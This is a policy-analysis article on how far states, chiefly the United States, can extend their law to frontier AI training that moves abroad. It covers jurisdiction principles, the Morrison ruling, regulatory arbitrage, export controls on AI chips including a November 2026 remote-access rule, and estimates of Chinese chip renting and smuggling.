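# How Far States Can Follow AI Research That Moves Offshore

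## Ways of leaving, and a state's legal reach beyond its borders

AI research moves offshore when work that one state restricts goes on in another. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are usually called frontier developers. If a state limits the size of their training runs or requires safety tests before a run starts, and the same run then takes place in another country, the rule loses much of its effect. The model still gets built, any danger it poses can still cross the border, and the state has fewer people and machines within its reach. How much of the rule's effect the state can recover depends on its levers, the legal or economic tools it can use to influence conduct outside its territory.

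The levers work on things a developer cannot do without. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists what a company would have to move to become fully independent of the US government: chips, employees, money and intellectual property. The most valuable intellectual property is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because whoever holds them can run the model. A developer also needs customers.

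Each of these gives a state a possible hold. Chips are bulky, and a frontier developer would have to move millions of them, so a state can require a licence before they cross its border. Staff have passports and usually want to be able to come home. Money passes through banks, and a large international bank will not risk its business in the United States for one client. Customers at home can buy only what the state allows on its market. Weights are harder to control because they are a file, and the state's hold on them is mostly the threat of punishing whoever takes them out of the country. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, cautions that interventions become blunter the further up this supply chain they are made. A control on chips, for example, affects everyone who wants them, whatever they plan to train.

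### Four ways out

Research can end up abroad in four ways.

1. A domestic developer puts data centres abroad. Its headquarters, owners and most of its staff stay where they were, and only the computing moves.
2. A developer moves its headquarters and ownership abroad. Moving the legal seat or headquarters is called redomiciling. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore before Meta bought it, a purchase that China later reversed.
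3. Researchers leave to found or join a foreign firm. They take what they know, while the chips and the weights stay with their old employer.
4. A foreign developer with no ties to the state does the research instead. Nobody departs, but the restricted work happens all the same.

Real cases can mix these ways of leaving. For example, researchers might resign, raise money in a second country and rent chips in a third. Redwood Research believes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres to frontier developers, currently have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, though it found no good figures for where each developer's computing power is located.

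### Whose law applies abroad

No general treaty settles how far a state's laws may reach. The rules are customary and grow out of what states do and what other states tolerate. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* sets out the grounds states rely on, three of which matter most here.

Territorial jurisdiction covers conduct inside a state's borders, whoever engages in it. A Japanese company that runs a data centre in Ohio has to follow US law there.

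Nationality jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they are. France, for example, requires French companies to watch for human-rights and environmental risks among their suppliers in other countries. States largely accept this power, but they accept it less readily when a government extends it to its companies' foreign subsidiaries. The United States does this in its sanctions on Cuba, which also bind foreign firms under American control. It has kept this practice despite international protest. This matters for an AI developer whose foreign data centres belong to a foreign subsidiary.

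Effects jurisdiction covers conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. The standard example is a cartel. Companies agree abroad to raise prices, consumers at home pay more, and the home competition authority prosecutes. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law that American lawyers rely on heavily, also includes conduct *intended* to have such an effect. Its successor, as quoted in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates.

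Ryngaert warns that jurisdiction based on effects would absorb every other kind if any effect, however slight, were enough. He notes that the United States and Europe clashed over this kind of jurisdiction repeatedly in competition cases in the later twentieth century. For AI, a claim based on effects is easy to justify when a company trains a model abroad and sells it at home. It is much harder to justify when a training run's only effect at home is the risk of a future accident, because no accident has happened and nobody intends one.

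A government worried about such a run might turn instead to the protective principle, which covers foreign acts that threaten a state's security even without direct effects on its territory. Espionage and counterfeiting currency are the classic cases. According to Ryngaert, most observers would also apply the principle to administrative rules based on national security, and international law largely leaves each state to define its own security. The principle is therefore broad, but a state that uses it to claim power over foreign laboratories has little ground to object when a rival does the same to laboratories on its territory.

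An older, more permissive view comes from the 1927 *Lotus* case between France and Turkey, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws abroad except where a specific rule forbids it. Ryngaert doubts that states act this way. In practice they first look for one of the accepted grounds.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

All of these grounds concern the power to make rules. Enforcement jurisdiction, the power to compel people by arrest, seizure or inspection, normally stops at the border. Beyond it a state needs the consent of the state on whose territory it wants to act, and without that help, Ryngaert notes, its rule may remain a dead letter. (He adds that the strict version of this limit has come under pressure in cyberspace.)

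Under nationality jurisdiction, the United States could forbid its citizens to work on unlicensed training runs anywhere in the world. But FBI agents could not enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi to count the chips or arrest an American engineer working there. They would have to wait until she came home or ask the Emirati government to extradite her. A government can refuse extradition if the act is not also a crime under its own law, and a country that attracted AI developers by leaving them alone is unlikely to have criminalised such work.

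A state can always act on whatever remains at home. It can fine a parent company, freeze a bank account or hold back the next shipment of chips. The four ways of leaving differ greatly in what stays behind.

If a developer only builds data centres abroad, its whole organisation stays within the home state's legal reach, and a court there can punish the parent company for what happens at the foreign sites. Once a developer has fully moved abroad, much less remains within reach, so the state's best chance to act is earlier, while chips, money and model weights still have to leave the country.

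Researchers who emigrate one by one are harder to stop. The state can prosecute them for stealing weights, but it can't as easily keep them from using what they know. Redwood Research guesses that this knowledge probably isn't enough for them to compete with the companies they left. The guess isn't based on data, and it would be less likely to hold if a rich foreign backer gave the researchers plenty of chips.

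If a foreign developer has no ties to a state, the state has nobody to arrest and no assets to seize. It can withhold things the developer wants, such as chips or access to customers, or try to persuade the developer's own government.

### When a statute is silent

Even where international law would let the United States regulate conduct abroad, US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The leading modern statement of this presumption against extraterritoriality is the US Supreme Court's *Morrison et al. v. National Australia Bank Ltd. et al* (2010).

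National Australia Bank, whose ordinary shares did not trade on any US exchange, bought a Florida mortgage-servicing company called HomeSide in 1998. In 2001 it wrote down HomeSide's value by $450 million and then by another $1.75 billion, and the bank's share price fell. Australians who had bought the shares in Australia sued in New York under the main US statute against securities fraud. They alleged that HomeSide's executives had doctored their financial models in Florida and that the bank's management had known.

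The investors lost, 8 to 0. For decades, lower courts had tried to work out whether Congress *would have wanted* the statute to cover a given foreign transaction. The US Supreme Court rejected that approach: "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none." The investors argued that they wanted only a domestic application, since the deception took place in Florida. The Court held that the statute focuses on the purchase and sale of securities in the United States, so it did not matter where the deception originated. SCOTUSblog's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* summarises the holding as meaning that the fraud law does not cover foreign deals even if they have an effect in the United States. So even if international law allows a state to regulate foreign conduct because of its domestic effects, a particular statute may not reach that conduct.

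The presumption guides how courts read statutes but does not limit what Congress may do. Congress soon afterwards passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which let the government and the securities regulator, but not private investors, sue over foreign transactions, as the commentary *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd* records.

The lesson for AI is mostly that a legislature that wants to reach offshore training has to say so in the law. Suppose a federal law requires safety tests before anyone trains a model above a certain size, but doesn't mention other countries. Under the reasoning in *Morrison*, a US company could argue that the law's focus is training, that its training takes place in the Gulf, and that it doesn't matter that the order to start came from San Francisco. If the law focused instead on *offering* a model to American users, it would cover both that company and a foreign one.

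### How firms and states play the differences

Moving work to escape a rule is a form of regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm exploits differences between two countries' laws. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* says the patchwork of AI rules encourages this, and cites safety audits that developers find too burdensome as one trigger. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give a more detailed account in *AI regulation*, where they model the problem as a game in three steps. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory, which takes few extra resources because its police and agencies are already there. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market or evade the rule. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad.

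Lancieri and colleagues use "evasion" to mean moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the country left behind. Their example is Google Books. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and offered the resulting service to Europeans too. European copyright law did not reach the copying because it had not happened in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues compare the scanning to training and the display of snippets to deployment, and they see the same gap in AI. It is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU, which gives developers a reason to train elsewhere.

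Such a company is exposed to pressure because it hopes to sell back into the first country. A developer that wants its models mainly for its own research, or is content to sell elsewhere, does not fit the definition, and conditions on market access would barely affect it.

Governments sometimes take the third step. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe adopted the effects-based approach as cartels became international. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which obliges US-based companies to produce data under a warrant wherever it is stored. The FBI still cannot raid a server abroad, but it can make the company at home fetch the data. Companies know that governments can respond this way, and Lancieri and colleagues think this is partly why evasion is fairly rare, even among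 firms that sell purely digital products.

A finished AI model is a digital product in this sense, since it costs almost nothing to copy and anyone can reach it over a network. Training is closer to heavy industry. Lancieri and colleagues expect the chip shortage to ease and data to become the more basic constraint. If they are right, the control a state has through chips will weaken over time. Redwood Research expects chips to remain the bottleneck for any company that tries to leave. Much of the case for using chip controls as a lever depends on which view is right. Lancieri and colleagues wrote with the shortages of 2022 and 2023 in mind, and a need for millions of chips does not suggest that the constraint has gone away.

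A company that moves can share its gains with the country that receives it, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules light and let others bear the consequences. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, incentives that Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched. They see four possible results: many local regimes side by side, international harmonisation, one large market's rules spreading everywhere (the "Brussels effect"), or fragmentation. For AI they predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments consider AI leadership too important to let foreigners set the rules. In a shorter version of the argument, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold read the Trump administration's deregulatory order of January 2025 as an invitation to companies to move to the United States.

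This model is stylised and supported by illustrations, and it does not measure how often firms relocate. Its best examples come from copyright, tax and competition law, where a host country mostly gains jobs and revenue. A country that takes in a frontier developer may also gain a military advantage, which would make it less willing than Ireland to yield to foreign pressure. Arbitrage can also work without anyone moving. Redwood Research observes that AI companies have already used the prospect of relocation to fend off regulation, and such a threat is effective only to the extent that the state cannot stop them.

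### The rules in force in late 2026

There is still fairly little binding law for AI developers to escape. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, including providers based elsewhere. Some US states have acted, including California, which passed a transparency law for frontier developers (SB 53), but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds only bills at the federal level. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The US chip controls are binding, and they changed again in November 2026, but most of them serve a different purpose, which since 2022 has been to deny advanced chips to China, as The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates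 Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) describes. One Biden administration rule would have required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it.

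## How US export controls apply to chips in other countries

US law can follow chips further abroad than anything else a frontier developer needs. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. If an item is "subject to the EAR", anyone who ships it across a border or passes it on inside a foreign country may need a BIS licence. US-made goods stay subject to the EAR wherever they go. Many goods that have never been in the United States are also subject to the EAR, including most advanced AI chips.

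### One chip from California to Malaysia

Nvidia's engineers in California, for example, design the H100, an AI chip released in 2022, and send the design to TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan. Sending technical data abroad is an export, like shipping goods, so US law applies before the chip is made.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, then makes the chip in Taiwan. US export controls still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made item if its maker used US technology, software or equipment.

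For AI chips, the rule applies only to items that meet two conditions. The item must be of a listed kind, mainly chips above a certain performance (category 3A090 in BIS's numbering) and computers that contain them (4A090). It must also be a direct product of specified US technology or software, or be made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The H100 meets both conditions, since it is on the list, Nvidia designs it with US software, and TSMC makes it in plants that use many US machines. A simple washing machine chip isn't on the list, even if it is made with some of the same machines.

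BIS expanded this rule in October 2023, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. It now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip covered by the rule is subject to the EAR wherever it goes, but a particular shipment does not necessarily need a licence.

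The chip goes from TSMC to a company that builds servers, often with eight chips in each. Even if that company is also Taiwanese, a foreign-made chip in category 3A090 that is subject to the EAR remains so after it is built into a foreign board or server (National Law Review, 2026). For many other products this step would end US control, because a foreign-made product is generally not subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value (the *de minimis* rule).

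The server next goes from Taiwan to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Under US law, this is a re-export, a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Until November 2026, a Malaysian buyer without a Chinese parent company needed no licence for it, but most Malaysian buyers now need one.

US law still applies once the server is running in Johor. If the operator sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is a "transfer (in-country)", which can also need a licence. BIS also considers a switch "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" a transfer, even if nobody touches the server (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

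A chip may never enter the United States, so the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces its rules through companies that depend on the United States. Nvidia is American, TSMC needs American machines and spare parts, and a data center operator that wants next year's chips needs its suppliers to keep selling to it.

The foreign direct product rule doesn't fit easily within the usual grounds of jurisdiction. TSMC makes the chips outside US territory, and goods don't have a nationality as people and companies do. BIS cites national security and foreign policy to justify its chip controls, so they are closest to the protective principle.

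### Why chipmakers can't avoid US technology

The rule works because it is extremely hard to make an advanced AI chip without US technology. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and engineers can lay out that many only with specialised design software. Three suppliers dominate the market for this software. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is German-owned but grew out of an American firm.

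A chip factory needs machines from several countries. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, is a leading maker of the machines that coat silicon wafers before printing and develop them afterwards. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make much of the equipment that deposits and etches layers of material and inspects the result. To avoid the rule, a chipmaker would have to replace the American machines and software, then spend years getting the substitutes to work together.

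The same division of labour limits what the United States can do alone. A US machine on the production line can be enough for it to claim jurisdiction over the finished chip. But to prevent a foreign factory from being built at all, it also needs some control over the Dutch and Japanese machines, or the agreement of those governments. According to Mondaq, BIS's tool controls of October 2023 appear to be an attempt to match recent Japanese and Dutch ones. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more rules that base US jurisdiction on the use of US technology. If someone builds a competitive production line without US technology, these rules will not cover its chips.

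### Destination, headquarters and end use

A chip subject to the EAR doesn't always need a licence. The requirement can depend on where the chip is going, who is buying it, or what the buyer will do with it.

| Basis of the control | Section of the EAR | A shipment that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | 742.6 | A Thai university orders H100 servers |
| Headquarters | 744.23(a)(3) | The German subsidiary of a Chinese company orders them |
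| End use | 744.24 | A Norwegian data centre orders them to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company |

The destination control now covers about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). It generally applies regardless of who the buyer is, although some buyers are exempt.

The headquarters control dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It applies to a company anywhere in the world if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of about two dozen arms-embargoed destinations, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Without this control, a Chinese company that couldn't import chips to Shanghai could buy them through a subsidiary in Frankfurt. Some companies doubted that the headquarters control was still in force after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI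 Diffusion Rule, a broader scheme from the Biden administration. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the control was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS reviews applications under most of the newer licence requirements case by case, so an exporter that needs a licence may still get one. For direct sales to D:5 countries and companies, however, BIS starts from a presumption of denial, with a limited exception for weaker chips going to China and Macau, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS created that exception in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

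Until late 2026, no US export control plainly covered remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could apparently rent time on H100s owned by a Malaysian company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand for rented chips.

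### The rule of November 2026

BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which was released on 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November. As an interim final rule, it binds companies immediately, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. BIS's press release (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this odd remark as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

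The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. This section requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in question. The requirement applies in every foreign country, including US allies.

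BIS anticipated several ways around this limit. If an operator splits a customer's chips between "linked data centers", whose networks let them share work as one pool, their combined capacity counts toward the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the control also covers a customer from outside the D:5 countries if it trains models for, or supplies them to, a company from a D:5 country such as China.

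It is less clear whether covered customers are counted together or separately. WilmerHale describes the threshold as applying to the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, while Katten advises operators to track computing power by customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit if they were counted together, but none would come close if they were counted separately.

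The rule doesn't apply to chips inside the United States because nobody has exported them. National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't, by its terms, cover a Chinese company that rents chips located there.

#### Knowing the customer's customers

How the controls apply depends on what the supplier knows. Under the EAR, knowing of a prohibited use includes being aware that one is highly probable, and BIS expects suppliers to collect evidence that they have no such knowledge. Suppose an operator in Johor orders 2,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips from a distributor. The distributor must obtain the operator's checks on its own customers and be able to show them to BIS. Those checks must cover both ownership and control, direct and indirect, so they would have to identify a Singaporean customer whose controlling owner lives in Beijing. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information,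 BIS presumes that the distributor knew of a prohibited use, unless the distributor resolves the doubt before shipping.

The duty continues after delivery. If the operator in Johor later takes on a large Chinese customer, it needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. Suppliers making unlicensed shipments have to tell recipients of this obligation. National Law Review therefore advises suppliers to watch for changes of use after delivery as well.

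Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS warns that they may otherwise "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but hasn't had an answer by the deadline.

The data-centre control has one exclusion, for computing power that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The exclusion applies only if the supplier files a report with BIS, and it doesn't cover systems that generate new text, images or software. Katten found that the exclusion conflicts with one passage of BIS's preamble, under which existing operators of recommender systems would still need a licence after the 90 days.

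#### New countries, and a warning to governments

The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destination control, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. When BIS reviews an application, it looks at how well the country's own export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement.

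Companies headquartered in the US, or with a US ultimate parent, are exempt from the requirement in these five countries if the supplier files monthly reports. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

Law firms disagree on whether to count the United Arab Emirates as a sixth newly licensed country. Holland & Knight includes it, while Legal 500 says the rule preserves the favourable terms the UAE received in July 2026. Both say that most shipments to the UAE need a licence but certain preapproved companies are exempt. Legal 500 adds that BIS presumes approval when it reviews applications, which is much more favourable than the treatment of China. That presumption would matter more to a developer choosing between Abu Dhabi and Johor than whether the UAE counts as newly licensed.

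BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It says it might restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips going there, or lower their standing in the US export control system. It could also temporarily ban exports to foreign companies and individuals involved in the evasion, or put them on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need special licences. BIS has so far only threatened these measures, but the threats give a host government a reason to do some of the enforcement that the United States can't do there itself.

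#### Chips of one's own design

A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already tightened this route by requiring factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country of concern or one of the five countries newly subject to licensing. It also requires a licence for certain chips, whatever their destination, if BIS has neither approved nor authorised their designer. Holland & Knight notes that designers from Israel, among other places, can't qualify as "authorised" and will be affected immediately unless BIS has approved them individually.

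In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights.

### How much computing the threshold allows

To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip

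12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review calculated the threshold for a range of hardware, and puts it at 95 servers with eight H100s each, or only 223 chips if they are B300s. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is low by industry standards. Ninety-five H100 servers draw around one megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts.

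What could a developer train with 758 H100s? Chips never run at their peak for a whole training run, so assume 40 percent of it, kept up for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to outside estimates; OpenAI has never published the figure. The allowance is enough for roughly a tenth of that in three months. The threshold limits how much capacity a customer has at one time, not the total it uses, so a developer could reach a little under half of GPT-4's training computation in a year. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act, would take more than ten years.

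These figures don't improve much with newer chips. Because TPP already includes speed, 12,000,000 TPP is at most 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second on any chip. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same allowance, though each is less precise.

A customer below the threshold therefore cannot come close to training a frontier model. It can still adapt an existing model or run one for a fair number of users. BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, which may be why it set the limit so low.

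### Whether BIS had the power to write the rule

BIS's description of the data-centre control as "a logical extension of existing controls" conflicts with its earlier advice. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The user receives the results of a calculation, and the chips stay where they are.

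BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would widen the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' remote use of technologies such as AI chips. The bill had some support from both parties but has not become law. Having backed it, BIS is in an awkward position when it claims that it already had this power. WilmerHale says that BIS apparently thought it needed a change in the statute, and that it is unclear whether the agency has the authority for every part of the new rule.

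BIS still has a reasonable case. Section 744.24 applies the licence requirement to hardware. A distributor in Taiwan that ships servers to Johor is re-exporting controlled goods, and BIS has long required licences for goods based on how the recipient will use them. The presumption against extraterritoriality, which the investors lost on in *Morrison*, isn't much of an obstacle either, since the 2018 Act expressly covers re-exports and transfers within foreign countries.

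This case is much weaker for servers already installed. If an operator in Johor replaces a Malaysian customer with a Chinese one, it still owns the same machines in the same building. BIS has to argue that the change of customer is a transfer of the chips. The 2018 Act supports this somewhat by defining an in-country transfer to include a change of end use. But if renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR, as BIS used to say, it is hard to see why a new renter would change the chip's legal status. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift.

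The older headquarters control applies to an export if it is "for an entity" from a D:5 country. BIS now maintains that these words have *always* covered chips in a third country if such a company bought them, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. If BIS is right, some of the rentals that companies had thought lawful since 2023 involved violations, and it tells those responsible to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

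The courts may never settle the matter, because even an operator that sues BIS and wins will still want more chips, and many of its future orders may need a licence from BIS. BIS's threat to restrict future exports is effective partly because BIS doesn't have to prove that the earlier rentals were illegal.

### Aiming the controls at a developer that leaves

Rules aimed at China would need considerable changes before they could hold a US company that trains abroad to escape a rule at home.

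Suppose a frontier developer in San Francisco orders 50,000 chips for its own data centre in Johor, intending to start a training run there that US law would forbid. The data-centre control doesn't apply, because the developer has its headquarters in the United States and isn't working for a company from a D:5 country. The new licence requirement for Malaysia doesn't apply either, if the supplier files its monthly reports. In Norway, the developer would need no licence and nobody would have to file those reports. The present chip controls therefore leave a US developer largely free to move its computing abroad, as long as it keeps its headquarters at home.

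This is deliberate. In its press release, BIS talks about promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology, and American companies' data centres abroad are one way to do that. The exemption's monthly reports do at least let BIS see how many advanced chips go to US companies in the five countries, though not what those companies do with them.

The rules would restrict the developer more if it moved its headquarters as well. A company that redomiciled to Singapore would lose the exemption for US companies, and it would need a licence for chips in Singapore or any of the other four countries. If it designed its own chips, it could also lose the easier treatment given to some designers. A move to London would matter much less, since chips for an ordinary British company in Britain don't need a licence. Researchers who joined a foreign firm would be subject to whatever rules applied to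 that firm. Whether a foreign developer with no American ties needs a licence likewise depends on where it has its headquarters and data centres, and hardly at all on how dangerous its models are.

To reach the company in San Francisco, BIS would have to change the trigger for the licence requirement from the location of a customer's headquarters to the way the chips will be used. A new end-use control could require a licence if anyone will use the chips to train a model above a certain size without the tests or approval that US law requires at home. Much of section 744.24 could stay as it is, including the customer checks, the treatment of linked data centres and the duty to seek a licence when the use changes. BIS would have to remove the exemption for US companies or make it depend on their following the domestic rule.

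The threshold could be much higher than the present one. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days, at 40 percent of peak speed, needs about 32,500 H100s, or some 515 million TPP. That is 43 times the current limit, so few ordinary cloud customers would come near it. But a developer could stay below it by using half as many chips for twice as long. To prevent this, the rule would have to count the operations in the whole run. A data centre operator could estimate that number from its records, but the chip supplier, which BIS can most easily punish, cannot know it when shipping the hardware.

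BIS would also need a different justification. It defends the November rule on the grounds that advanced models could help foreign militaries and intelligence services, for example to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A government could make a similar argument about an untested American model trained in Malaysia if the model itself were dangerous, but the argument would be much harder to make for a domestic rule about transparency or copyright. The Remote Access Security Act might not help either, because its stated purpose is to address access by foreign adversaries, which would not include a San Francisco company.

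Export controls are harder to apply to chips that are already abroad. If a developer had installed 50,000 chips in Johor before Washington restricted training at home, BIS would have to treat a forbidden run there as a change of use that needs a licence. BIS now applies the same disputed theory to chips that foreign operators rent to Chinese customers. It could still refuse the developer new chips, which would hurt more with each new generation of hardware, but the 50,000 already installed would keep working in the meantime.

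## How well the chip controls have held abroad

China has been the main target of US chip controls since October 2022, and its experience is the best evidence of how far such controls can limit AI research in another country. Chinese developers have still obtained advanced computing power by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, buying smuggled ones, using chips stockpiled before the bans, and turning to chips made in China.

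These sources are easiest to compare in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers as a multiple of an H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this measure ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. It probably overstates what Chinese chips can do, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

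Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips while renting the chips was still apparently lawful, according to National Law Review. Asia Times recounts a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers there.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the largest Chinese developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were also training AI models offshore, in leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. The Irish Times ran the story as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). According to Techzine, the practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Digital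 Watch's *AI development by Chinese companies shifts abroad* notes that the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources and that Reuters couldn't verify the report.

BIS had warned suppliers in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies in rented data centres was a red flag for possible military-intelligence use or weapons development, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag calls for further checks but doesn't forbid a sale.

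The deals kept growing. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia (The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026) summarises the story). That is equivalent to about 82,000 H100s, or roughly a hundred times the limit BIS has since set for Chinese customers at a foreign data centre. A B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips averaged 40 percent of that for 90 days, they could perform

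36,000 × 2,250 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations

This is more than ten times the outside estimate for GPT-4 and would exceed the threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act. If the deal went through as planned, ByteDance could train a very large model without importing any chips into China.

Nvidia began to limit such rentals in November 2026 by telling data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. BIS's new rule followed within weeks. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Existing operators still have time to get licences, so it is too early to tell how much renting will stop.

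### Smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up publicly alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. That gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the likely volume each sold, which gave about 700,000.

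The two results are close, but they depend on much of the same journalism and some of the same court cases. The most important unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and reporters discover between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, so its estimate of the total is justifiably wide. At the high end of that estimate, most of China's AI computing power would come from smuggled chips.

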